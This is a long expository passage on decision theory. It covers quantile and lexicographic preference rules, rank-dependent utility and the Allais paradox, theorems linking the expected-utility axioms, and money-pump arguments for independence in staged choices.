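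Suppose the cut-off is one half, and consider a lottery that pays $10, $40 or $100 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. It dominates a lottery that pays $10 with probability 0.3 and $40 otherwise, and is dominated by one that pays $100 with probability 0.3 and $40 otherwise. The rule values both of these at $40, so it must value the original lottery at $40 too, which is the median. Other cut-offs give other quantiles by the same reasoning, and the semicontinuity condition determines the value exactly at the cut-off.

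The modal rule satisfies ordinal covariance, so dominance is the condition in Chambers's theorem that excludes it. *One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) shows that a slightly stronger form of covariance, which also allows relabellings that merge neighbouring amounts, makes the other two conditions unnecessary. If a lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, its most likely outcome is A. Merging B and C creates a single outcome with probability 0.6, which becomes the most likely. The modal rule fails the stronger condition because its answer changes even though the relabelling does not change A.

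Fadina and colleagues also prove a version for preferences. If an agent has a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries, finds every lottery exactly as good as some sure amount, and never reverses a preference when the amounts are relabelled, then it ranks lotteries by a quantile, unless it is indifferent between all lotteries or prefers lower quantiles to higher ones. The result does not apply to Manski's series of tie-breaking quantiles, because under that ranking there may be no sure amount exactly as good as a given lottery.

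*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) replaces ordinal covariance with a weaker condition called locality. Locality requires that a lottery's value stay the same when probability is moved only among outcomes above that value, or only among outcomes below it. This allows a wider family of rules, in which the required probability level can vary with the outcome.

### The case for quantiles and its cost

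These theorems make quantiles hard to avoid for an agent that can only rank outcomes. Rostek gives careers, school grades and online ratings as examples of outcomes that have an order but no obvious distances between them. An agent can compare median grades without assigning utilities to the grades.

Quantiles are also insensitive to extreme outcomes. The St. Petersburg game has an infinite average payoff, but its lower median is $2, because the player wins that amount half the time. An agent that uses the median doesn't have to estimate the tiny chances of enormous prizes, and it can rank gambles whose averages don't exist.

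Ranking lotteries by a quantile, such as the median, also makes some calculations easier. In a problem Manski discusses, an agent pays for several independent offers at once and keeps the best one. The chance that all n offers fall below some amount is the chance for one offer raised to the power n, so the quantiles of the best offer follow directly. If offers are spread evenly between $0 and $100 and each costs $5, the median gain after costs is $45 with one offer, $60.70 with two, $64.40 with three and $64.10 with four, so an agent that maximises the median buys three.

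The drawback is that the agent ignores much of what could happen to it. Under the median rule, it would turn down a guaranteed $100 for a 51% chance of $101 and a 49% chance of losing everything it owns. It won't buy fire insurance unless the chance of a fire is at least one half, because the premium lowers the median and the payout only improves outcomes below it. In the St. Petersburg game, multiplying every prize above $2 by a million wouldn't raise the amount it would pay to play.

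A low quantile can discourage an agent from spreading its risks, even though it looks more cautious than a high one. Suppose two bonds each have a 4% chance of becoming worthless, independently of each other. An agent that ranks lotteries by their 5% quantile values putting all its money in one bond as if repayment were certain, because the chance of default is below 5%. If it splits the money evenly, the chance that at least one bond defaults is 7.84%, so it values the split as if it would lose half. It therefore prefers to put everything in one bond.

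Banks use a quantile of this kind, called Value-at-Risk, and critics object that it fails to reward diversification. Rostek replies that practitioners typically use it to limit which investments they consider, then choose among those by average return. She accepts that an agent that cares about the spread of outcomes shouldn't choose by quantiles.

Manski argues that any rule that respects dominance should count as rational, and that expected utility has no special status among such rules. In his view, an agent wants to choose well from the options it has, and needn't be consistent across choices it will never face. By that standard, the median rule isn't irrational for violating independence, but the modal rule is irrational for preferring a dominated lottery.

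### Do people choose by quantiles?

De Castro and colleagues tested the idea on 61 undergraduates at the University of Arizona in early 2020. Each student made 242 choices between a safer lottery, which paid $6 or $10, and a riskier one, which paid $2 or $16 in half the choices and $2 or $24 in the other half. The choices covered every combination of probabilities in steps of 0.1.

The researchers fitted an expected utility model and a quantile rule to each student's choices. The expected utility model set the utility of a payment equal to the payment raised to some power. Both models had one adjustable number and allowed for random errors. The quantile rule predicted more choices correctly for 19 to 25 students and expected utility for 35 to 40, depending on a technical threshold. The average estimated quantile was 0.42, a little below the median.

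These choices don't show whether the students used a quantile rule. The riskier lottery always had both the highest payment and the lowest, $2, so a student with a fixed quantile would choose it whenever its chance of paying $2 was low enough, whatever the odds in the safer lottery. A student who just avoided large chances of a bad result, without thinking about quantiles, would make the same choices.

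In the second part of the experiment, the students chose a rule for a computer to use on their behalf. Three of the six rules maximised the average of the payment, of its square root or of its square. The other three maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. The students chose from these six rules eight times, with different payments each time.

Nineteen students chose quantile rules at least five times out of eight, and 29 chose averages that often. The 19 are weak evidence, because about 22 students would have chosen quantile rules that often if everyone had picked at random. A stricter threshold of seven choices is more informative. Ten students reached it with quantile rules, when random picking would have produced about two, and 12 reached it with averages. The other 39 switched between the two types more often.

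De Castro and colleagues conclude that 30% to 50% of their participants behaved more like quantile maximisers than expected utility maximisers. They acknowledge that a more flexible utility function, or a theory in which people distort probabilities, might fit the lottery choices better.

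## Adding back one axiom: independence without continuity, continuity without independence

Quantile and worst-case rules violate both independence and at least one form of continuity. Adding back one axiom at a time shows what each contributes. An agent that satisfies independence but not continuity still compares average utilities, but it may need several utility functions, ranked by priority. If the agent instead satisfies continuity and respects stochastic dominance, a single number for each lottery is enough to represent its preferences, even without independence. Each lottery is then as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the gamble's probability of the best outcome can serve as the lottery's number, which needn't be an average of utilities.

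### A ranked list of utilities

In 1952, Melvin Hausner worked out for the RAND Corporation what independence implies without continuity. In his theory, called lexicographic expected utility, the agent has a list of utility functions. It prefers the lottery with the higher average on the first function, looks at the second function only if those averages are equal, looks at the third only if the second averages are equal too, and so on. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel explain in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989) that with finitely many outcomes, preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy the first axiom and independence. The list then has fewer functions than there are outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, the list may have to be infinite.

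Suppose an agent cares first about survival and second about money. Its first utility function assigns 1 to survival and 0 to death. Its second is the number of dollars it receives. Plan S has a 0.1% risk of death and pays nothing. Plan T's risk of death is higher by one in a trillion, and it pays survivors $1 billion.

| | Average of first utility | Average of second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plan S | 0.999000000000 | 0 |
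| Plan T | 0.998999999999 | About 999 million |

The agent chooses S, and would still choose it if T paid a trillion dollars. If the two risks were exactly equal, it would choose T for as little as one dollar.

These preferences satisfy independence because mixing both plans with a third lottery shrinks the difference between them by the same factor at every level, so the first level at which they differ and the direction of that difference stay the same. Continuity fails because the agent prefers living with $100 to living with nothing, and living with nothing to death, but any mixture of living with $100 and death is worse than living with nothing. Maximin violates continuity in the same way, but a maximin agent does not always prefer the smaller risk, whereas the lexicographic agent does.

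Three outcomes are enough to show why independence leads to a ranked list. Under independence, a preference between two lotteries depends only on how their probabilities differ. Suppose X differs from Y in the same way that X′ differs from Y′. Then the even mixture of X and Y′ is the same lottery as the even mixture of X′ and Y. If the agent prefers X to Y, then by independence it prefers the even mixture of X and Y′ to that of Y and Y′. Since the first mixture is also the even mixture of X′ and Y, independence implies that the agent prefers X′ to Y′.

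Each change in probabilities is therefore an improvement, a worsening or neither, whichever lottery it starts from. In the triangle of lotteries over A, B and C, a change is a direction, and two improvements in a row are also an improvement. Unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, the improving directions fill half a circle and the worsening ones fill the opposite half, leaving two opposite directions on the boundary between them. If the agent is indifferent to moves along the boundary, one utility function is enough and continuity holds. If one boundary direction is an improvement, the agent needs a second function to rank lotteries that differ only in that direction. For the agent that puts survival first, these are the lotteries with equal risks of death. With more outcomes, the boundary has more dimensions, and the same argument repeats within it, one dimension lower each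 time.

The lower functions on the list can be changed in more ways than the first without changing the preferences. In an example that Blume and colleagues take from John Chipman, an investor first minimises the chance of ruin and then maximises expected wealth. The second function gives ruin a value of -1, but -1,000,000 would produce the same preferences, because the investor uses this function only to compare gambles with equal chances of ruin.

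Chipman also considered someone who first maximises the chance of reaching a target level of wealth. This first step alone is the utility mass rule, which divides all outcomes into two tiers. A second utility function then distinguishes outcomes within each tier. Chipman used this to explain why the same person might gamble and buy insurance. A lottery ticket may offer their only chance of reaching the target. Insuring their house leaves that chance unchanged, but raises their expected utility if the second function is risk-averse.

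A single number can replace the list if it is allowed to have infinitely small parts. Let survival be worth 1 and each dollar ε, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. No number of dollars is then worth even a trillionth as much as survival. In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) prove that such numbers can represent any complete, coherent preferences over a suitable set of gambles. An agent is incoherent if it would accept a set of exchanges that together cannot leave it better off in any state, and either it strictly prefers at least one of the exchanges or it ends up with a dominated gamble. They don't need to assume transitivity, because swapping around a cycle of preferences would be such a set of exchanges.

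Another version moves the list from the agent's utilities to its beliefs. In *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, the agent has one utility function and several probability distributions in order of priority. An ordinary expected utility maximizer is indifferent between two acts whose outcomes differ only if an event of probability zero happens. Here, a later distribution can break the tie by giving that event a positive probability, even though the first gives it zero.

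### One catastrophe, and rewards collected in steps

Hausner's theorem leaves open how many utility functions an agent needs. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give a condition under which it needs exactly two. They suppose that one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. If the agent's preferences also satisfy the first axiom, independence, and continuity among lotteries with no chance of this catastrophe, it must prefer whichever lottery is more likely to avoid the catastrophe. If two lotteries are equally likely to avoid it, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility given that the catastrophe doesn't happen.

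The assumption covers only the choice between some risk and none, but independence extends it to any difference in risk. A 10% risk and a 20% risk share a 10% chance of catastrophe. Removing this shared part leaves one lottery with no risk and another with a risk of one in nine. The agent prefers the first, so by independence it also prefers the 10% risk to the 20% risk.

Shakerinava and colleagues then apply the theory to an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards along the way. They add an axiom called memorylessness. It requires that, after any event, the agent ranks possible futures as it would have without that event, unless the event ends the process and makes it indifferent to what follows. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

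u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a table of multipliers. The table lets higher-priority amounts affect lower levels, but never the reverse. With a single catastrophe, the first entry tracks the risk, and the second counts later rewards only in so far as the agent is likely to avoid the catastrophe.

In one example, an agent has four steps to cross a grid, and leaving certain squares carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. At one square, the agent gives up a large reward on the right because the left is safer. At another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. The agent therefore needs to know both the risk and the reward in each direction to choose its next move.

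### Do the lower levels ever matter?

The case for giving up continuity is that some concerns seem too minor to weigh against others at any odds. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who prefers green socks to red ones. Under continuity, they must be willing to give up some small chance of immortality to get the green socks. The essay expresses doubt that rationality requires this.

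However, if a minor concern matters only when there is an exact tie on the major one, it may never matter. For example, buying socks from one shop rather than another means a slightly different journey, and so a different risk of a fatal accident. The essay points out that when an agent can't tell which option is better on the major criterion, it should usually keep thinking about that criterion rather than turn to the minor one.

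Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises a similar problem for moral theories on which some reasons have infinitely more weight than others. Such a theory must handle cases where a weightier reason might apply but isn't certain to. Huemer argues that these theories risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. Lexicographic expected utility is open to the charge of being too demanding, because it gives even a one-in-a-trillion risk complete priority.

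One reply is that exact ties do occur, sometimes by design. If two routes are both certain to reach a destination, only their travel times are left to compare. A model with only a few possible levels of risk, such as the grid, has many ties. A deadline can have a similar effect. The essay gives the example of someone bidding in the final seconds of two online auctions for socks. If they can't tell in time which purchase is better for their chances of immortality, it seems reasonable to choose by colour.

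A second reply is to give the major criterion priority only above some threshold. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and ignoring sufficiently small risks is a natural way to attempt this. But thresholds conflict with the axioms the lexicographic agent was supposed to keep.

Suppose an agent maximises expected income but accepts no more than a 1% risk of death. It prefers $200,000 with a 0.8% risk to $100,000 with none. Mixing each option evenly with a lottery that pays nothing and has a 2% risk of death raises the risks to 1.4% and 1%. The agent must then take the mixture with the $100,000 option, which reverses its preference and violates independence. Shakerinava and colleagues note that limits of this kind also violate continuity, and that the best plan under such a limit may depend on where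 the agent starts or require it to choose at random. Limits on single acts also let risk accumulate, since two independent acts with a 0.8% risk each have a combined risk of about 1.6%.

Some planning algorithms use a margin instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action that comes within a small tolerance of the best on the first criterion, then chooses among those by the next. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses a similar procedure and ignores the tolerance at the last criterion. This can violate the first axiom itself. Take three options and a margin of 0.5 percentage points:

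| | Chance of survival | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| P | 99.0% | $1 million |
| Q | 98.6% | $2 million |
| R | 98.2% | $3 million |

The agent chooses Q over P and R over Q, since each pair is within the margin. But P is 0.8 points safer than R, so the agent chooses P over R, and its preferences form a cycle. Offered all three, it discards R and takes Q, although it would take R if P weren't available. If the agent instead sorts survival chances into fixed bands, its ranking is transitive, but mixing can push one option into another band and reverse a preference.

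The last reply is that lexicographic preferences are a limit of ordinary ones. For any finite set of lotteries, we can multiply the second utility function by a small enough positive number, add it to the first, and get the same ranking, because the nonzero differences in the first function have a smallest size. The agent with plans S and T, for instance, chooses like someone who values survival at more than about $10²¹. No finite value works for all lotteries, since the difference in risk can be arbitrarily small and the payment arbitrarily large. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that single-number rewards may be enough for a particular task in a known and fixed environment, and that cases in which an agent truly cannot trade one aim against another may be uncommon.

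*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) argues that moral absolutists can use orthodox expected utility theory to answer their critics. A utility function with an upper limit shows how the two might fit together. Suppose money has a utility that rises from 0 towards 1 but never reaches it, and death has a utility of -1,000,000. No sum of money makes up for certain death, or even for a one-in-a-million risk of death. But the agent would accept a one-in-a-trillion risk for $1 billion, provided that sum has a utility well above one millionth. The agent therefore gives life absolute priority over money when the results are certain, but not in every gamble.

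### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais presented the best-known case against independence in the early 1950s. It involves two choices, which a draw from 100 numbered tickets can describe:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Risky alternative | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 11% chance of $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
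| 10% chance of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose the sure million over the risky alternative, but prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found the same pattern with smaller sums in 1979. Of their subjects, 82% took the certain payment in the first choice and 83% took the larger, less likely payment in the second.

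These choices violate independence. On tickets 1 to 11, both decisions offer a choice between $1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million in the first decision and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes, so by independence they shouldn't affect the preference. No utility function can produce the common choices, because moving from the safer option to the riskier one changes expected utility by 0.10u($5 million) + 0.01u(nothing) - 0.11u($1 million) in both decisions.

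Dropping continuity while keeping independence doesn't help, because a lexicographic agent's choices also satisfy independence. Blume and colleagues describe a theory by Itzhak Gilboa that changes both axioms. The agent first compares the worst possible outcomes, then combines the worst outcome with expected utility. It takes the sure million because the alternative could leave it with nothing. In the second decision, both options could leave it with nothing, so expected utility can favour the $5 million.

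### Weighting chances by rank

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, explains the Allais choices without giving up continuity. Expected utility, as in the proof about stochastic dominance, is the worst outcome's utility plus each step up multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far. Rank-dependent utility applies a function r to each of those chances before multiplying. With outcomes numbered from worst to best, the value of a lottery is

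u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ - u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ - u₂) + …,

where Pₖ is the chance of outcome k or better. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Let r(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 1.5. The sure million has a value of 1. The risky alternative has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so its value is

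0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.9801 + 0.005 = 0.9851.

The agent takes the sure million. In the second decision, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015. The agent therefore takes the chance of $5 million. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the riskier option both times, because its expected utility is higher in the first decision (1.04 against 1) and in the second (0.15 against 0.11).

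In both decisions, the riskier option gains 0.005 from the step up to $5 million but reduces the chance of winning anything by one percentage point. Under this r, falling from 100% to 99% lowers the option's value by 0.0199, while falling from 11% to 10% lowers it by only 0.0021.

The function r must apply to the chance of getting an outcome *or better*, not to each outcome's own probability. If the agent squared the separate probabilities, it would give an even chance of $100 or $101 a total weight of only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. It would then prefer a certain $100 to this lottery, even though the lottery dominates. With Quiggin's formula, if r is strictly increasing, raising the chance of reaching any level raises the lottery's value, so the agent respects stochastic dominance. If r is also continuous, a mixture's value changes continuously with its probabilities, so the continuity axiom holds.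 Quantile and worst-case rules come from functions r that jump from 0 to 1.

A limited form of independence still holds. If two gambles give the same result on some tickets, we can change that result in both without affecting the preference, as long as the change doesn't alter how the tickets rank by payoff. The Allais choices don't meet this condition, because tickets 12 to 100 pay more than ticket 1 in the risky alternative but less in the 11% chance of $1 million.

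The philosopher Lara Buchak uses the same formula in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) to describe rational preferences, and calls the theory risk-weighted expected utility. Economists often interpret r as a distortion of the probabilities. For Buchak, the probabilities are the agent's actual beliefs, and r measures how much the agent cares about doing well in the better part of the gamble compared with securing a good minimum.

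Buchak's theory separates two reasons for caution. Someone might refuse to trade $100 for an even chance of $200 or nothing because the second $100 would matter less to them than the first. Expected utility theory has to explain the refusal this way. Under Buchak's theory, both sums could matter equally, and the person might still refuse because they want to avoid ending up with nothing. If r(p) = p² and utility equals the number of dollars, the bet is worth only $50.

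The second kind of caution doesn't weaken as the stakes get smaller. An agent with this r, constant utility per dollar and no other risks would accept a 50-50 bet only if it could win more than three times what it could lose, even if the possible loss were one dollar. An expected utility maximiser with a smooth utility function would accept almost any favourable bet if the stakes were small enough.

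### Smooth preferences

Mark Machina took a more general approach in 1982, assuming only that the agent ranks lotteries by a function that varies smoothly with their probabilities. Just as a short stretch of a smooth curve looks straight, such a function behaves almost like expected utility when the probabilities change only slightly. Each lottery therefore has its own local utility function, which we can use to work out whether the agent would welcome a small change to that lottery.

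For example, suppose the agent assigns a value of 0 to winning nothing, 1 to winning $1 million and 1.15 to winning $5 million. It scores a lottery by its average value plus half the square of the chance of winning anything.

| | Average value | Half the square of the chance of winning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Risky alternative | 1.005 | 0.49005 | 1.49505 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.00605 | 0.11605 |
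| 10% chance of $5 million | 0.115 | 0.005 | 0.12 |

The agent makes the usual Allais choices. The local utility of a prize is its value plus the current chance of winning. Near the sure million, the two prizes have local utilities of about 2 and 2.15, so it isn't worth giving up an 11% chance of the first for a 10% chance of the second (0.22 against 0.215). When the chance of winning is only about 10%, the local utilities are about 1.1 and 1.25, and the same exchange is worthwhile (0.121 against 0.125).

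Machina showed that many results of expected utility theory still hold if every local utility function has the relevant property. For example, an agent respects stochastic dominance if all its local utility functions assign higher numbers to better outcomes. He explained the Allais choices by supposing that local utility functions reflect more caution as the agent's prospects improve.

*Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) also relaxes continuity. It keeps the first axiom and requires preferences to be continuous in the probabilities, but it restricts continuity in the prizes. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of $40 or slightly more than $40. When the difference shrinks to zero, the two branches merge into a certain $40, and the agent's valuation can jump. The paper also applies independence only to lotteries with the same structure of branches. Adding the same outside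 prize to two such lotteries can't reverse the preference between them.

### Can the Allais choices be rational?

Against the usual two-stage defence of independence, Buchak argues that an agent chooses a whole lottery, which has features that no single outcome has, such as a guaranteed minimum or a wide spread. On ticket 1, the person who turned down the sure million loses a guarantee that the person who turned down the 11% chance never had. In her view, rationality requires agents to choose good means to their ends, but it leaves them some freedom in how they weigh better possibilities against worse ones, just as it does in deciding what to want.

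Leonard Savage gave the main reply by applying the two-stage defence to a table of tickets like the one above. In each decision, the choice affects the prize only if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, and on those tickets the two decisions offer the same options. Savage had made the usual choices himself when he first considered such gambles. After drawing up the table, he changed his preference in the second decision and concluded that he had corrected an error.

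The table shows what someone must accept to keep the usual choices. But it settles the matter only for someone who already agrees that results on other tickets don't affect how much ticket 1 matters, and Buchak denies this. Critics of her theory therefore often argue from cases where the agent learns part of the result before choosing.

Defenders of independence can also accept the choices and redescribe the outcomes. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a sure million may feel much worse than someone who gets nothing from a gamble that would probably have failed anyway. If these are different outcomes, the choices needn't violate independence. This works for someone who expects to feel regret, but not for someone who expects none and simply wants a guaranteed minimum.

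*VNM expected utility theory* discusses a parent who is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but prefers to toss a fair coin. Independence requires her to be indifferent between the toss and either gift, since the toss is a mixture of two equally good options. Counting "receives the car after a fair toss" as a separate outcome removes the conflict. But according to the essay, this weakens the theorem, which assumes that the source of the probabilities doesn't matter to the agent.

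The essay also suggests applying the axioms only to strong preferences, those for which the agent would give up some chance of an important outcome. The parent may then toss the coin if doing so doesn't reduce the chance that one of the children gets the car. But she isn't allowed to prefer a lottery that gives each child a 49% chance of the car and leaves a 2% chance that neither gets it. This treats fairness as a tie-breaker, which suits a parent who cares about it very little but not one who would accept that 2% chance for its sake.

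### What the axioms imply about one another

In *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018) prove that even without independence, two continuity conditions and a weak form of consistency can force preferences to be complete and transitive, as the first axiom requires. One condition is the better-and-worse form of continuity, which they apply whenever the agent prefers one lottery to another. The other is Herstein and Milnor's, under which comparisons of "at least as good" or "at most as good" still hold at the limit of a series of mixtures. The consistency requirement is that indifference is transitive, and that a preference between two options survives replacing either with something equally good. The agent must also have at least one strict preference.

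The main step towards completeness is to show that two options must be comparable if the agent prefers both to a third. Suppose the agent prefers both V and W to B but cannot compare V with W. Start at B and gradually mix in more of V. At first, the mixtures are worse than both V and W. Suppose this stops being true at some point. By the limit condition, the mixture at that point is still at most as good as V and at most as good as W. If it were exactly as good as either, V and W would be comparable, so it is worse than both. By the other condition, so are the mixtures slightly further on. The mixtures therefore stay worse than both V and W all the way to V itself. This is impossible because V can't be worse than itself, so V and W must be comparable.

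An agent with gaps in its preferences must therefore violate one of the continuity conditions or the consistency requirement. Galaabaatar and colleagues describe someone who prefers a for certain to b for certain, but can't compare any other pair of lotteries over a and b. This preference satisfies the limit condition, but it disappears if a is even slightly less than certain. They call such preferences fragile. The theory of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in which several utility functions must all agree, also allows fragile preferences. If two lotteries tie on one function and differ on another, making the better lottery even slightly worse on the first function can make the two incomparable.

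Galaabaatar and colleagues describe completeness and full transitivity as hidden assumptions in the continuity conditions, and compare them to the independence condition hidden in von Neumann and Morgenstern's original axioms. Their result makes it harder to treat continuity as just a technical convenience, but it doesn't show that rational agents must have complete preferences, because someone who accepts incomplete preferences can reject one of the continuity conditions instead.

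Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, assume only independence and that each lottery is at least as good as itself. They do not assume completeness, transitivity or continuity. An agent with such preferences behaves as if it had many utility functions, arranged in groups that they call coalitions. The agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when every coalition includes at least one function that gives X an expected utility at least as high as Y's.

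Adding the other axioms narrows this structure. If preferences are complete and continuous, any two coalitions must have a function in common. If they are transitive and continuous, each coalition can consist of a single function, which gives the rule that all functions must agree. With all the axioms, only one function remains, which gives ordinary expected utility.

Majority voting shows how an agent can satisfy independence and still have cyclic preferences. Let an agent have three utility functions:

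| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second function | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third function | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If every pair of functions is a coalition, the agent prefers one lottery to another when at least two functions rank it higher. The agent's preferences can then cycle, as in Condorcet's example, if two functions rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Independence still holds because mixing both options with a third lottery doesn't change how any function ranks them. Fishburn's skew-symmetric theory also allows cycles, but Hara and colleagues point out that it does so only when the agent violates independence.

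If preferences satisfy every axiom except transitivity but contain no cycles of strict preference, one function can belong to every coalition. With finitely many outcomes, a sure outcome that this function ranks highest is then at least as good as every lottery, because every coalition contains a function that ranks it highest.

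## Choices made in stages, with chance in between

In many decisions, chance determines part of the outcome before the agent has to choose. Someone waits for a test result and then picks a treatment, or hears whether a job application succeeded and then decides where to live. The person can plan beforehand, and each plan amounts to a lottery. An agent with a complete and transitive ranking of lotteries can therefore rank its plans, but it may no longer prefer the plan it ranked highest when it is time to carry it out.

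Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by their medians. It has a 75% chance of getting to choose between two options, a 65% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of $101. If it doesn't get that choice, it has a 10% chance of $100. Whenever it wins no prize, it gets nothing. (The probabilities come from MacIver's example of how the median rule violates independence. Only the extra dollar is new.)

| Plan | Chance of a prize | Median result |
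|---|---|---|
| Take the 65% chance of $100 | 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.5125 | $100 |
| Take the 60% chance of $101 | 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.475 | Nothing |

Beforehand, the agent prefers the plan of taking the 65% option. But if it gets the choice, it compares medians of $100 and $101 and takes the 60% option.

The preference reverses because of the branch in which the agent has only a 10% chance. While that branch is still possible, it lowers the overall chance under both plans, and only the plan with the 65% option stays above one half. Once the agent knows it has avoided that branch, both options are well above one half, so the agent chooses the one with the extra dollar.

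If the agent foresees this, it knows that without a commitment it will have a 47.5% chance of a prize, and so a median outcome of nothing. Suppose someone offers to bind it to the 65% option for $99. It accepts, because it then has a 51.25% chance of finishing $1 ahead, and so a median of $1. It would pay any sum below $100 for the same reason. The $99 deal gives it a 48.75% chance of losing $99, although it could have followed the same plan for free by taking the 65% option when the choice came.

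The Allais choices lead to the same trouble. In an example from *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), an agent called Frieda learns whether the draw is one of the 11 tickets that matter before she chooses. If it is, she can take $1 million for certain or a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Her options are the same whether the other 89 tickets would have paid $1 million or nothing. Suppose she takes the sure million in both cases. If the other tickets would have paid nothing, her behaviour amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million, which she would have rejected at the start for a 10% chance of $5 million. If she instead takes the gamble in both cases, she goes against her original preference when the other tickets would have paid $1 million.

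### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond built a general argument on cases of this kind in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988). He considers behaviour in decision trees, which are diagrams of choices and chance events in the order they occur. He requires behaviour to be consistent in subtrees, so that an agent partway through a tree does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. He also requires that the possible results of an agent's behaviour depend only on which results are available, not on how the tree arranges them.

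Independence then follows. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. In one tree, it gets Z with probability 1-p and otherwise chooses between X and Y. By consistency in subtrees, it takes X if it gets to choose, so the whole tree gives it the lottery pX + (1-p)Z. In another tree, it chooses at the start between pX + (1-p)Z and pY + (1-p)Z. Both trees offer the same lotteries, so it must choose pX + (1-p)Z here too.

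Hammond's requirements also imply a ranking, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had to assume. Suppose an agent chooses first between Z and a further choice between X and Y. If it is willing to end up with X in this tree, it must be willing to take X when only X and Y remain. If it would also accept Y from that pair, it must be willing to end up with Y in the tree. Its choices from two options and from three are therefore consistent in the way Arrow's result requires, provided it chooses something at every point. So the same two requirements support both the first axiom and independence. Continuity doesn't follow from them, and Hammond adds it to reach expected utility.

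An opponent can reject either requirement. Bradley and Stefánsson call them consequentialism and reduction in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. Consequentialism requires a choice to depend only on what could still happen. Reduction requires the agent to rank each plan as it ranks the single lottery that the plan amounts to. Gustafsson's name for the first requirement, decision-tree separability, is clearer because "consequentialism" also names a moral theory.

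Hammond criticizes an agent for choosing differently in two decision trees, but the agent may reply that the trees are different. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* therefore considers it more promising to object that the agent can be led to a sure loss, as in a money pump.

### The money pump for independence

*Money-Pump Arguments* describes a scheme against any agent that prefers X to Y but prefers pY + (1-p)Z to pX + (1-p)Z. The median chooser is such an agent, with the 60% option as X, the 65% option as Y and the 10% chance as Z. The agent starts with pY + (1-p)Z and knows the whole scheme:

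1. It can pay a small sum to keep what it has, which ends the offers.
2. If it refuses, chance decides whether it gets Z. If it doesn't get Z, it can keep Y or swap it for X.

The agent would make the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to choosing pX + (1-p)Z. It prefers pY + (1-p)Z, even after a small payment, so it pays. It could have had the same lottery for free by refusing both offers, so it is worse off by the payment however the chance event turns out.

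The argument uses the same premises as the money pump against cyclic preferences. It assumes that the agent foresees its own later choices and would pay at least a small sum for a lottery it prefers (the median chooser would pay anything below $100). It also assumes that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational, and that preferences are irrational if they would force such a payment in any possible situation.

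This argument relies more on the remaining premise, decision-tree separability, than the argument from cycles does. In both, the agent has to ignore offers it turned down, but here it also has to ignore a chance event that affected its whole plan, and choose between X and Y as if Z had never been possible.

The pump doesn't require complete or transitive preferences, but it works only when mixing *reverses* a preference. An agent also violates independence if it prefers X to Y but is indifferent between the two mixtures. Gustafsson handles this case by replacing X with X−, a version of X so slightly worse that the agent still prefers it to Y. The mixture with X− is worse than the mixture with X, so by transitivity the agent prefers the mixture with Y to the mixture with X−. Mixing now reverses the agent's preference for X− over Y, so the pump applies.

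That extension needs completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle, which says that making one part of a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse. A maximin agent rejects this principle because it finds all lotteries that could give the worst outcome equally good. The basic pump doesn't work on a maximin agent either, since mixing never reverses its preferences, so the case against maximin rests on dominance rather than exploitation.

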